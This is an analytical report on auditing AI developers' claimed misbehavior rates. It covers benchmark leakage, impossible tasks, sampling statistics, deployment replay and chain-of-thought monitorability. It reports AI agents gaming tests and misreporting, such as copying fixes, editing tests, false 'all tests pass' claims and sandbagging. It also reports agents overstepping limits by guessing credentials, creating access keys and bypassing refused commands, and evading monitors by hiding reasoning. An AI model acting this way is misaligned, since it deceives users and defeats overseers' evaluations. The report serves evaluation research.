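Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes how Cursor had an AI auditor read 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 at its "Max" reasoning setting. The auditor saw the problem and the full transcript, but not whether the run had passed. It found that the agent had copied the finished fix nearly word for word from the public web in 57% of the runs, and had extracted it from the repository's stored history in another 9%. The auditor classified 63% of the successful runs as retrieving a known answer.

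Cursor then blocked both routes. Its software replaced the repository's history with a single starting entry before each run, then restored the original history for scoring. It also cut off network access, except to an approved list of sites for installing software packages. Opus 4.8 Max fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than one point.

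The drop in score can be much smaller than the cheating rate. If 63% of Opus 4.8's successes came from retrieval, it retrieved the answer and passed on about 55% of all tasks, yet sealing the environment lowered its score by only 14 points. It could probably have solved about three-quarters of those tasks without retrieval. The unsealed test shows how often the model takes an available shortcut, and comparing it with the sealed test shows how much the model's score depended on those shortcuts.

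The drop could also have happened because the restrictions broke some of the tasks. In *Permission Denied* (2026), researchers could show that 82 of 89 tasks were still solvable under strict security permissions, but they had to write new solutions for 32 of the 82 because the original ones no longer worked. If Cursor had broken many tasks, though, Opus 4.6 should have lost more than a point. Cursor's willingness to publish a result so unflattering to its own model is also reassuring, although the company has a private benchmark that it prefers to public ones.

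Jain gives no error rate for the auditor. He also does not say whether the instructions prohibited looking up the fix, so some people would call part of this retrieval resourceful rather than dishonest. He notes that attempts became more common when the prompt told the model to work without stopping.

The environment can also change how models compare. On a related benchmark, SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2.5 beat Opus 4.6 Max by 79.2% to 76.3% in the ordinary environment and lost by 71.6% to 76.1% in the sealed one. Similarly, the cheating rate in the invented claim could fall from 6% to 1.5% without any improvement in the model if the developer tested the previous model with the history in place and sealed the environment before testing the new one. An outsider with both versions of the environment could settle this by running both models in each.

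### Making tests realistic

Even a faithful rerun of an artificial test may not show how a model behaves in real use, because a model that recognizes a test may behave better than usual. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) studied this problem in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, using Petri, a tool in which one AI model acts as an auditor and invents scenarios to test another. When the auditor invents the system prompt, tools and code itself, they often contain signs that the scenario is fake.

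The researchers wrote five scenarios in which the target model had to debug code with an impossible test and was told not to modify the tests. They ran 10 audits of each. To measure realism, they used the same kind of comparison as OpenAI's Codex simulation. An AI judge saw two transcripts, one from an audit and one from the first author's own use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and had to pick the real one. The judge wrongly chose the audit 4.6% of the time. When the auditor could draw on a library of real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases, this rose to 32.8%.

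However, the added realism did not significantly change how often the target, Claude Sonnet 4.5, cheated. With 50 audits in each condition, the study could easily have missed a change of ten percentage points. The more realistic audits were also recognizable most of the time, and Kissane and colleagues suggest that some models might change their behavior only when they are almost certain which situation they are in. So the study is good evidence that real materials make a test more convincing, but not that they would change a reported cheating rate.

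Real materials also have limited value if the scenario itself is suspicious. In a test where the model learned it was about to be shut down and could prevent it, rewriting the scenario raised the judge's error rate from near zero to 15.0%, and adding real materials raised it only to 19.3%.

*OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* argues that OpenAI's honeypot test is contrived and probably easy to recognize. The post points out that GPT-6 Astra's advantage over GPT-5.6 Sol shrinks to a factor of two or three in more realistic work environments. But those tests also measure different behaviors, so realism may not explain the smaller advantage. An outsider with OpenAI's code could put the honeypot into a more ordinary-looking task and see whether GPT-6 Astra still leaves it alone.

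### Tasks that nobody can complete honestly

Zhong and colleagues built their tasks by altering two existing benchmarks. In one version, an AI model changed the expected result of a single test, so that a function that should return 4 had to return 5. In the other, the model kept the original test and added a second one that contradicted it. The instructions told agents that the written specification took priority over the tests, so any run that passed the tests must have violated the specification. The grader's count of passes is therefore also the count of successful cheats, which avoids most of the problems with using judges.

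The altered tasks still need checking. For those based on real software bugs, the researchers ran the original fix and an empty fix against the new tests. They discarded a task if either fix passed, which removed 8.8% of the single-change tasks and 3.4% of the contradiction tasks. They could not do this for the short programming problems because those had no standard solutions.

GPT-5 passed the tests for 76% of the software bugs where one test had been changed, but for only 2.9% of the short problems altered in the same way. Some models edited the tests. Others wrote workarounds, such as a value that compared as equal to anything, or a function that counted how often the test had called it and changed its answer accordingly.

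Like honeypot rates, these rates do not estimate how often models cheat in ordinary work. The loosest prompt also asked the model to follow the specification and to pass all tests. A model that passes the tests is following half of that request, so part of the 92% rate in the table may reflect contradictory instructions rather than willingness to cheat.

Anthropic runs its own impossible-task tests, but Zhong and colleagues note that its system card for Claude Opus 4.1 did not disclose how the company constructed or scored them. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives that model's hacking rate on impossible coding problems as 37.5%, or 20.0% with a prompt against hacking. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 are 45.0% and 37.5%. On impossible tasks in a graphical desktop, the same kind of prompt seems to have raised Opus 4.6's rate from 24.0% to 31.6%.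 Without the tasks, outsiders can't tell whether this is a real effect or a quirk of a few scenarios.

Tests can also contain impossible tasks by accident. While training Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found that some tasks opened on a login screen but came with no password. Models learned to guess common credentials such as "admin", and in extreme cases created new access keys to get around the login. Anthropic then tested this behavior in other environments, and every Claude model it had released tried to get past the login in every run. An audit concluded that around half of Anthropic's computer-use environments rewarded hacking or made it possible. The company had checked new environments before using them, but the older models it used for these checks were not capable enough to find the hacks.

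Public benchmarks have similar defects. *CodeAssay* (2026) reports an audit of 188 coding tasks. In 28 of them, the tests checked for behavior missing from the task description, so an honest agent could fail through no fault of its own. Another 59 had tests too weak to tell good solutions from bad ones, which makes cheating easier. *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026) reports inconsistent materials in 338 of 1,507 security tasks (22.4%), including 110 where the description and the patch pointed to a different flaw from the reference target. Not all of these tasks are impossible, but such defects are clearly common.

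Even a small share of impossible tasks can dominate a low cheating rate. Suppose a model cheats in 1% of runs on solvable tasks and 50% of runs on impossible ones. In a test with 2,000 runs, the result would depend on the mix:

| Runs on impossible tasks | Cheating on impossible tasks | Cheating on solvable tasks | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20 | 1.0% |
| 20 (1%) | 10 | 20 | 1.5% |
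| 200 (10%) | 100 | 18 | 5.9% |
| 500 (25%) | 250 | 15 | 13.3% |

The second and third rows nearly reproduce the invented claim. If the developer tested the previous model when 10% of the tasks were broken, then repaired most of them before testing the new one, the rate would fall from about 6% to 1.5% even if the two models were identical. The developer might not realize that the repairs had lowered the rate, because repairing broken tasks is good practice.

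With the environment code, an outsider can look for impossible tasks by running the reference solution through the grader. If the solution fails, something is wrong with the task. Anthropic did this for ProgramBench, in which agents must rebuild a program from its compiled version, and excluded 34 of the 200 tasks because the original program failed too many of the tests. Developers should report separate rates for solvable and impossible tasks, since a combined rate depends mostly on how many of the tasks are impossible.

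To find tests that are too weak, an outsider needs to submit deliberately bad solutions and see whether the grader accepts them. Running the reference solution won't reveal such tests. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) describes a task to add a cache (a store of recently used data). The tests covered only the error cases, so a cache that stored nothing would have passed.

### Published tests and leakage

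When a test is public, outsiders can reproduce a developer's results. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Anthropic measured Claude Opus 5 at 52.3% and Claude Fable 5 at 42.0%. The public leaderboard lists them at 51.8% and 44.5%, differences that Anthropic considers within the noise. A low cheating rate would be harder to reproduce closely than these ability scores. Even if an outsider reran all 2,000 runs of the invented test perfectly, chance alone could produce from about 15 to 45 cheating runs instead of 30.

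The main objection to publishing tests is that later models may train on the tasks, after which the test stops working. Gray Swan keeps its items private for this reason. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* gives both flawed tests and training leakage as reasons for dropping that benchmark. If a misbehavior test leaks, a model could also learn to behave well in that particular scenario, so its measured misbehavior rate would fall while its conduct elsewhere stayed the same.

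Agents can also look up a public test while taking it. One agent in Cursor's study found an online copy of the benchmark that included the hidden tests and the correct solution. CAISI's *Background* mentions that when the testing company Scale AI blocked access to Hugging Face, which hosts many benchmarks, models' performance fell by about 15%. Network rules can reduce this kind of leakage, but not leakage through training data.

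The objection is sound, but it applies mainly to the tasks, the solutions and the hidden checks. The time limit, the network rules and the scaffold reveal no answers, so developers could publish them at little risk. Secrecy also doesn't stop a developer from training on its own test, or on something very similar. Readers need to know how a test relates to training, whether or not the test is public. When OpenAI revised the GPT-6 Astra card's section on metagaming, it also clarified which of its alignment tests it had built after training.

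The developer could publish the tasks themselves once it has stopped using them. This places little burden on the developer, and expecting later scrutiny gives it a reason to report accurately. But publication comes too late for anyone deciding whether to buy or approve the model, and the developer may have withdrawn the model by then. If the replacement test follows the same template, publishing the old tasks also reveals what the new ones are like.

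Alternatively, the developer could publish a sample and withhold the rest. CAISI recommends sharing data on a representative subset for this reason. As with relabeling, the auditor should draw the sample at random. A sample works well for finding broken graders and unclear instructions, but less well for confirming a low rate. Suppose the 2,000 runs covered 500 tasks, and all 30 cheating runs came from 10 of them. A random sample of 50 tasks would have about a one-in-three chance of missing all 10, and rerunning the sampled tasks many times would not help. Publishing only a sample also makes later leaks easier to detect. If future models cheat less on the published tasks but not on the withheld ones, the published tasks have probably leaked.

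Developers can also generate new variants. Zhong and colleagues' method can automatically turn most coding benchmarks into new impossible tasks. To test hacking ability, OpenAI built a new version of ExploitBench from software vulnerabilities of the previous three months, because models might have seen older ones. New material can soon end up in training data, though. Anthropic used mathematics problems from papers posted in June 2026 to test a model whose training data ran to the same month, and could not rule out an overlap. New variants may also be harder than the old ones, or include more impossible tasks, so the developer should run an older model on both sets to see whether these differences alone change the rate.

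Alternatively, the developer can keep the withheld tasks and run them on an auditor's behalf. The auditor chooses the tasks and the number of repeats, and receives the transcripts. Nothing leaks, and the auditor can test the full set, including rare tasks that a sample would miss. But the auditor has to trust the developer to run the same code as before. The auditor could partly check this by inspecting the code on the developer's machines and by submitting a few scripted solutions that are known to cheat, to see whether the grader and the judge treat them as the developer says they should.

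For the invented claim, running the withheld tasks on the auditor's behalf would be the best check on the 1.5% itself. Also publishing a random sample of the tasks would let other researchers look for flaws that the auditor missed. Developers may still refuse to share environments that they also use for training, because they regard them as trade secrets. But that objection is commercial, and the sample would expose only a small part of those environments.

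## The sampling protocol: which runs were counted

Even with the developer's exact tasks and grader, an outsider can get a different rate by making a different number of attempts or excluding different runs. The sampling protocol records these choices, and without it readers cannot tell which runs are in the denominator of the reported rate.

### What the total counts

Suppose the 2,000 runs in the invented claim were 20 attempts at each of 100 tasks. On three tasks the model cheated in half of its attempts, and on the other 97 it never cheated. Suppose also that each run contained 50 tool calls and that each case of cheating took a single call. The developer could truthfully report any of these rates:

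| Unit | Cases | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with any cheating | 3 | 100 | 3% |
| Runs | 30 | 2,000 | 1.5% |
| Tool calls | 30 | 100,000 | 0.03% |

The rate per task depends on the number of attempts, because each attempt is another chance to cheat. If the model had instead cheated at random in 1.5% of its attempts at every task, it would have cheated at least once on about 26 of the 100 tasks.

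Developers use different units. While monitoring internal use of Claude Opus 5, Anthropic caught attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, and rarer attempts at illegitimate access, in fewer than 0.01% of completions. A completion is usually a single response from the model, and an agent may produce a hundred of them in one run. At that length, 0.01% of completions would be 1% of runs if every flagged completion came from a different run. Anthropic calls the rate comparable to that of Claude Mythos 5 and gives the same upper limit for Mythos 5.1. Because 0.01% is only an upper limit, two models can both be under it while one misbehaves ten times as often.

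The total also depends on which records the developer includes. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts that found three cases of Claude models gaining unauthorized access to outside systems. The search had missed some relevant transcripts, which contained a fourth case. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and tests unrelated to security, and found no others as serious. Anthropic did not present these counts as rates, but the first search would have given a rate of about 1 in 47,000 and the larger search about 1 in 120 million, for nearly the same incidents.

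### What a protocol should state

For every misbehavior rate, the developer should disclose:

- where the tasks or conversations came from, and their dates
- which ones it excluded, and why
- the number of attempts per task
- how much the model could reason before acting
- every prompt it tried, including those it dropped
- the stopping rule, which determines when to stop collecting runs
- how it counted refusals and crashed runs

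Dropped prompts matter because the choice of prompt can change the size of an improvement. On impossible tasks in a graphical desktop, *Reward Hacking* reports that Claude Mythos Preview hacked 13.3% of the time with a neutral prompt and 3.8% with a prompt against hacking, compared with the 24.0% and 31.6% mentioned earlier for Claude Opus 4.6. The newer model hacked a little over half as often as Opus 4.6 with the neutral prompt, and about an eighth as often with the prompt against hacking. A developer that tried both prompts and published only the result from the second would be reporting a real but very flattering result.

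Exclusions can remove the riskiest cases. For its simulation of GPT-6 Astra in Codex, OpenAI used only past tasks with at least one tool call and a workspace it could recover. Workspaces are probably harder to recover for tasks that rely heavily on outside systems, and those tasks may also give an agent more opportunities to do damage.

Refusals can change any score a lot. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Claude Fable 5's accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions was 93.18%, or 55.56% if refusals counted as failures. Including refusals in a misbehavior rate usually makes the model look better. If the model in the invented claim had refused in 500 of the 2,000 runs, its cheating rate would be 1.5% with refusals included and 2% without them. Crashed runs are harder to handle, because cheating can cause the crash. If an agent breaks the grader by tampering with the test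 machine, a developer that discards every run without a score will discard some of the cheating.

The stopping rule matters because early results vary so much. Suppose the true rate is 2% and the developer plans 2,000 runs, but will stop after 200 if the rate so far is 1.5% or lower. It would stop early about 43% of the time, and each time it would report a rate below the true one.

### How precise the 1.5% is

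A low count is uncertain even if the developer made every choice fairly. For rates near zero, statisticians often use the Wilson interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of runs, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 30 cases in 2,000 independent runs, the interval is about 1.1% to 2.1%.

However, 20 attempts at the same task are not independent. If a task has a weak grader, the model gets the same opportunity to cheat every time, so repeated attempts add less information than new tasks would. The within-task correlation, ρ, measures how much alike the attempts are. It is 0 if attempts at the same task are no more alike than attempts at different tasks, and 1 if they always have the same result. With m attempts per task:

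design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

The effective sample size is the number of runs divided by the design effect. When all the cheating is on three tasks, as in the example above, ρ is about 0.5. The design effect is then 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5, so the 2,000 runs give about as much information as 190 independent ones.

| Within-task correlation | Design effect | Effective sample | 95% interval for the 1.5% |
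|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2,000 | 1.1% to 2.1% |
| 0.1 | 2.9 | 690 | 0.8% to 2.7% |
| 0.5 | 10.5 | 190 | 0.5% to 4.4% |

The same correlation would widen the interval around the previous model's 6% to between 3.4% and 10.3%. The drop to 1.5% would still probably be real, since a gap this large would arise by chance only about one time in fifty. But 2,000 independent runs per model would provide much stronger evidence.

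Clustering this strong does occur. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated around 0% of the time in almost every environment of an unfinished benchmark from Goodhart Labs. Two environments accounted for most of the cheating and brought the average to about 10%. More runs in those two would make the average more precise but wouldn't show how common such environments are in other work. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated about three times as often as Fable 5.2 on this benchmark, while Gray Swan measured both at 4.1%.

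When a test finds no cheating in n independent runs, the upper bound on the true rate p is about 3/n, by the rule of three already used for relabeling. At that rate, the chance of seeing no cases, (1 − p)ⁿ, is about 5%. OpenAI's result of zero on its honeypot test would therefore be compatible with a true rate of up to 6% if it came from 50 runs, and up to 0.06% if it came from 5,000. Clustering raises the bound. If a model either always or never cheats on a given task, 2,000 clean runs on 100 tasks provide only as much evidence as 100 independent runs, so the upper bound is 3% instead of 0.15%.

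Comparing two low rates takes a lot of runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true rates p₁ and p₂ at the 5% significance level, a tester needs this many independent runs per model:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Distinguishing a 1% misbehavior rate from a 2% rate takes about 2,300 runs per model if the runs are independent. With 20 attempts per task and a correlation of 0.5 between attempts at the same task, it would take about 24,000. Testers who want a precise rate should therefore add more tasks before adding more attempts per task.

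OpenAI's Codex simulation was large enough to detect a difference between much lower rates. If the flags were independent, a gap as wide as 34 against 73 in 54,218 tasks would arise by chance about once in 6,000 times. Few outsiders have tens of thousands of realistic tasks. These intervals also cover only sampling error, so errors by the judge add further uncertainty.

### Rates under temptation and in ordinary use

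Two OpenAI tests illustrate how much provoked rates can differ from everyday ones. In one, the model encounters a barrier, such as an access error, and should respect it. In the other, a second AI model that reviews risky commands has just refused one, and the tested model should neither retry the command nor get around the refusal.

| Setting | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Worked around a barrier | 64% | 19% |
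| Retried or bypassed a refused command | 5% | 0% |
| Severe flags in simulated everyday Codex tasks | 0.135% | 0.063% |

Some of this difference comes from what OpenAI counted. The barrier test mostly covers low-stakes situations, and much of that behavior would not qualify as severe in the Codex simulation. Still, a customer could not have worked out the last row from the first two. The ratio between the models also differed, with GPT-6 Astra doing better by a factor of more than three on the barrier test and about two in the simulation.

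Monitoring of real use also finds low rates. Shapiro's *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks* (2026) describes OpenAI's monitoring of the coding agents its staff use. In about five months, the monitor reviewed tens of millions of runs, and around 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity, or at most about 1 in 10,000. Many of these alerts came from staff deliberately provoking the agents. OpenAI classes deception as "common" in this traffic, meaning less than 1%. It could not say with confidence how many cases the monitor missed.

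Buyers want to know this everyday rate before they commit to a model, but monitoring can measure it only after the model is in use.

### Forecasting ordinary use by replaying conversations

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, June 2026) reports a test of a way for OpenAI to estimate these rates before release. OpenAI later used the same replay method for GPT-6 Astra in Codex, but this study applied it mainly to ChatGPT. The researchers pick users' messages at random from recent conversations with an existing model, and the new model writes the next response. AI judges then flag misbehavior in these responses, and the share flagged for each type is the forecast. After release, the researchers apply the same judges to the new model's real conversations to see how close the forecast was.

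The new model writes only one response per conversation, so the simulation can't show how users would have reacted to it. In early experiments, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the estimates.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. All came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers excluded temporary chats, employees' chats, conversations with attached files, and all use of ChatGPT Enterprise, Codex, and the API (the interface for other companies' software). They acknowledge that their rates best represent the remaining use, which omits much of the work businesses do with the models.

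When the real rate of a type of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual test, which used difficult prompts that had caused misbehavior before, was right in 7 of 13. Across all tracked behaviors that changed this much, the simulation was right 84% of the time.

Forecasts of the rates themselves were more mixed. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the median error at a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would typically come out as about 15 or 7. The largest errors were around ten times worse. Some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 responses, were:

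| Behavior | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| False claims of completed work | 256 | 281 | 259 |
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The forecast for lying about tools was very accurate, and no one could have made it by looking at the previous model. The forecast for false completion claims was close, but the previous model's rate was also close. The worst miss was calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The simulation predicted that the rate would fall steeply, but it tripled.

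Across all 20 behaviors, the forecasts were no better on the study's main measure than assuming that nothing would change. They did better than that assumption for 8 of the 11 behaviors that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but nobody knows before release which behaviors will change that much.

To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. Because the users' messages then came from the right period, any remaining gap from the real rates had to come from the simulated environment. The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulation, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect that their software for generating responses differed from the product's, and they have since fixed this.

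Tools are a harder problem because the result of a web search or a command depends on the state of the outside world at that moment, and an agent's run can include hundreds of such calls. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm the test is supposed to predict. The researchers therefore had another model simulate the tools' responses, and tried this on about 120,000 runs by OpenAI staff in Codex. They gave the simulator the original run, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services.

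An AI judge comparing pairs of runs mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time without these aids, and 49.5% of the time with all of them. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own Codex tasks, its misbehavior rates were also close to the real ones. But the study doesn't compare its forecasts for GPT-5.5 in Codex with what GPT-5.5 later did, so there is still little evidence that the method can predict a new agent's behavior.

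Models rarely recognize replayed conversations as tests, which is an advantage over traditional tests. GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of the runs in every group of traditional tests. The advantage may be smaller for agents. In the later Codex simulation, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed signs of suspecting a test in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. GPT-6 Astra still had 57% fewer severe flags than GPT-5.6 Sol after OpenAI dropped every task in which either model showed such signs.

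The study also gives developers good reason to state the dates of the runs they counted. Misbehavior rates often varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next. Changes to the product's standing instructions may explain some of this. A developer that compares a good week of the new model with a bad week of the old one could report an improvement that has nothing to do with the model.

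Simulation still can't reliably detect very rare behavior. OpenAI's summary gives the limit as about 1 in 200,000 messages, and a failure that happens once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of a million.

### Starting from public conversations

Outsiders can replay public conversations, though not OpenAI's private ones. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) built WildChat, a dataset of a million conversations, by giving free ChatGPT access to people who agreed to share their chats anonymously. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three GPT-5-series models. Although the chats were two to three years old, the forecasts were off by an average factor of only 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations.

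Some predictions were much further off than the averages suggest. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the experiment to five models and found that 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. In the original study, the replayed chats correctly identified which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The predictions are accurate enough to separate common failures from rare ones, but not to reliably check a claim that one model's rate is half of another's.

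WildChat is least useful for checking claims about agents. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. For the six behaviors most closely tied to agents' work, including false completion claims, prediction errors were about 37 times as large as for the other behaviors. The invented claim concerns a coding agent, so WildChat would be almost no help in checking it. A public collection of agent sessions that users had agreed to share, including files and tool responses, would be much more useful.

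Outsiders also usually lack access to the models' full reasoning. Hiding this reasoning from the judge raised the average error for misaligned behavior only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty. Sheahan and Carroll also had OpenAI's full set of safeguards and judges that the company had already validated. An independent group would have neither, and it could compare its forecasts with real rates only if the developer published some.

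Public conversations are useful for comparing developers because every model can be given the same ones. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 judge the responses. For the 11 models that also had published scores from Petri, the two methods gave almost the same ranking. As an OpenAI model, GPT-5.4 might have favored the company's other models. The ranking hardly changed when OpenAI's o3 did the judging, but a judge from another company would have been a better check.

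### Fixing the protocol before the results are known

A developer that decides what to count after seeing the results can choose whatever gives the lowest rate. Suppose a model's true cheating rate is 3%, and the developer runs the invented test five times, each time on 100 new tasks with a within-task correlation of 0.5. On average, the lowest of the five results would be about 1.6%, and the developer could publish it without falsifying any runs.

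Advance registration makes it harder for a developer to choose which runs to count after seeing the results. The developer files its protocol with a public registry before running the test, and the registry records the date. Readers can then check whether the published analysis matches the protocol.

OpenAI's simulation study shows how this works in practice. Williams and colleagues registered their forecasts and statistical tests on March 6, 2026, before the release of GPT-5.4. After the release they improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on April 20, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. They then found two errors in the figures they were comparing against, and correcting them made their own method look worse. The paper reports the results at each stage as p-values, which give the chance of results at least this favorable if the simulation had no real advantage:

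| Stage | Against assuming no change | Against difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| First registration | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Second registration | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| After corrections | 0.66 | 0.047 |

A reader who saw only the middle row would conclude that the simulation clearly beat the difficult prompts. The final value is just under the usual threshold of 0.05, but the researchers say it should not count as confirmation because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. Their main hypothesis, that the simulation would beat an assumption of no change, failed. OpenAI's public summary omits this failure and compares the methods only on behaviors whose rates changed substantially. The registered plan shows that this comparison was not the main test.

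Registration doesn't stop a developer from privately trying several protocols and registering the one that worked best. It also doesn't improve a bad test, and a vague plan leaves the developer many choices later. For example, a promise to test "a representative set of coding tasks" would permit almost any selection.

If an outsider draws the sample, as in relabeling, the developer can't choose which runs are counted. The developer would first number the eligible tasks or conversations and give the auditor a cryptographic fingerprint of the list, a short code that would change if anyone altered it. The auditor would then generate random numbers, and the developer would run or label exactly the items with those numbers. The auditor never has to read the full list, which helps when it contains private conversations.

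But a random sample will miss any runs the developer leaves off the list, such as failed runs or all runs from one category of customers. Anthropic's first search for security incidents missed relevant transcripts in this way, apparently by accident. An auditor can look for gaps by comparing the length of the list with independent records, such as billing data or the number of jobs on the company's servers.

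The two safeguards work best together, with the developer registering the eligibility and counting rules before the auditor draws the sample. Neither helps if the model behaves well only because it detects that it is being tested. In one of peralice's environments, adding a line saying that the benchmark measured agents' behavior cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. A developer could register that prompt in advance, let an auditor pick the runs, and accurately report the 7%.

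## Reasoning traces and model internals: evidence of intent

Some labels depend on what the model believed, meaning only what its reasoning or internal state treated as true. Suppose a coding agent reports that it has fixed a bug, but the bug is still there. The report is a mistake if the agent believed it and a deception if it did not. An auditor can show that the report is false by running the code, but needs other evidence to tell whether it was a mistake or a deception.

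OpenAI similarly says in the GPT-6 Astra card that many highly destructive actions are incriminating by themselves, but subtler misbehavior can look just like an honest mistake. The card's example is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. The poor result is the same as if the model could not do the task.

### One transcript at four levels of access

In a hypothetical run, a user asks an agent to repair a function that reads dates and to confirm that all 40 tests pass. The agent edits the function and starts the tests. The log ends after 31 passes because the tests hit a time limit. The agent then tells the user that all 40 tests pass.

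| Evidence | What the judge sees | What the judge can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Actions and outputs | The edit, the incomplete log, the final message | Nothing in the log supports the claim, but the agent may have misread it |
| Summarized reasoning | "Reviewed the test results and prepared a report" | No more than before |
| Raw reasoning | "Only 31 finished. The rest would probably pass, so I'll say 40." | The agent knew that nine results were missing |
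| Internal activations | A lie detector gives the final message a high score | Deception is more likely, if the detector works on this kind of lie |

The first row is enough to label the run a false completion claim, but counting it toward a deception rate requires more evidence. If the raw reasoning had been "no failures listed, so all 40 pass", the same actions and final message would have been an honest mistake.

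The summary in the second row is accurate but useless, because it would fit both versions. An auditor who receives only summaries should at least compare a random sample of them with the raw text. A detector trained on activations, the numbers a neural network computes between input and output, would be most useful in runs where the model wrote little or no reasoning.

In AISI's simulated cybersecurity tests, GPT-6 Astra often asked the user for permission (81%) but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages (27%). In some of these cases, its raw reasoning identified the messages as automated. A judge who saw only the model's actions might conclude that it had mistaken an automated reply for approval.

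Outsiders can get some evidence of intent without reasoning traces by changing one thing and running the test again. After Apollo found false data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, it ran 20,000 control runs with prompts that explained how inaccurate data would do harm, and found no false labels. Careless errors at the original rate would have produced about 34. When asked follow-up questions, the model sometimes repeated its false claims or withheld corrections. This is good evidence that many of the false labels were not careless errors. But it applies to the runs as a group, so a judge could not use it to decide how to label any single run.

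### What a trace can leave out

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that reading a model's reasoning trace, also called its chain of thought, can be far more effective for detecting misbehavior than watching only its actions and outputs. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommend the practice but warn that it misses some misbehavior, as every known method of oversight does, and that it may not keep working.

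Traces can fail as evidence in several ways, one of which is that the stated reason may not be the real one. OpenAI tests for this by adding something to a prompt, such as a patient's own opinion in a health question, and comparing many answers with and without it. If the answers shift, the addition must have influenced the model. The answers to these health questions did shift, but GPT-6 Astra's reasoning often gave what looked like an independent medical rationale. A judge who read one such trace would have had no reason to suspect that the patient's opinion had influenced the answer.

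The opposite error also occurred on impossible coding tasks, where the monitor wrongly flagged some of GPT-5.6 Sol's clean runs because the reasoning contained suspicious material, including temporary hacks that the model later reversed. A model that considers cheating and then does the work properly has not cheated. Auditors who label traces therefore need a rule for thoughts that lead to no action, as well as one for failed attempts.

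It is also hard to tell whether a thought caused an action. OpenAI acknowledges that its judgments of oversight gaming rest on interpreting the text and are not causal.

Outsiders can study some of these problems themselves. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released most of the datasets in OpenAI's monitorability suite, along with the code for its main score. But outsiders would still need a closed model's raw traces to run the reasoning tests on it.

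### Newer models write less of their reasoning down

UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reported that many of the properties that support monitorability are weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated.

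Reasoning traces can miss intent when a model doesn't need to write its reasoning down. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article about the tests, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without any written working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best among the models tested was about 6 minutes. Both times are estimates of difficulty, and nobody knows how they translate to planning a cheat. But editing a test file probably takes much less thought than a 40-minute problem, so a model could decide to do it without leaving any sign in the trace.

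AISI also instructed models to leave particular content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, though they still struggled to sustain it over tens of thousands of words. AISI limits this finding to models that were explicitly instructed to do so, and gives no figure for how often models omit content in ordinary use.

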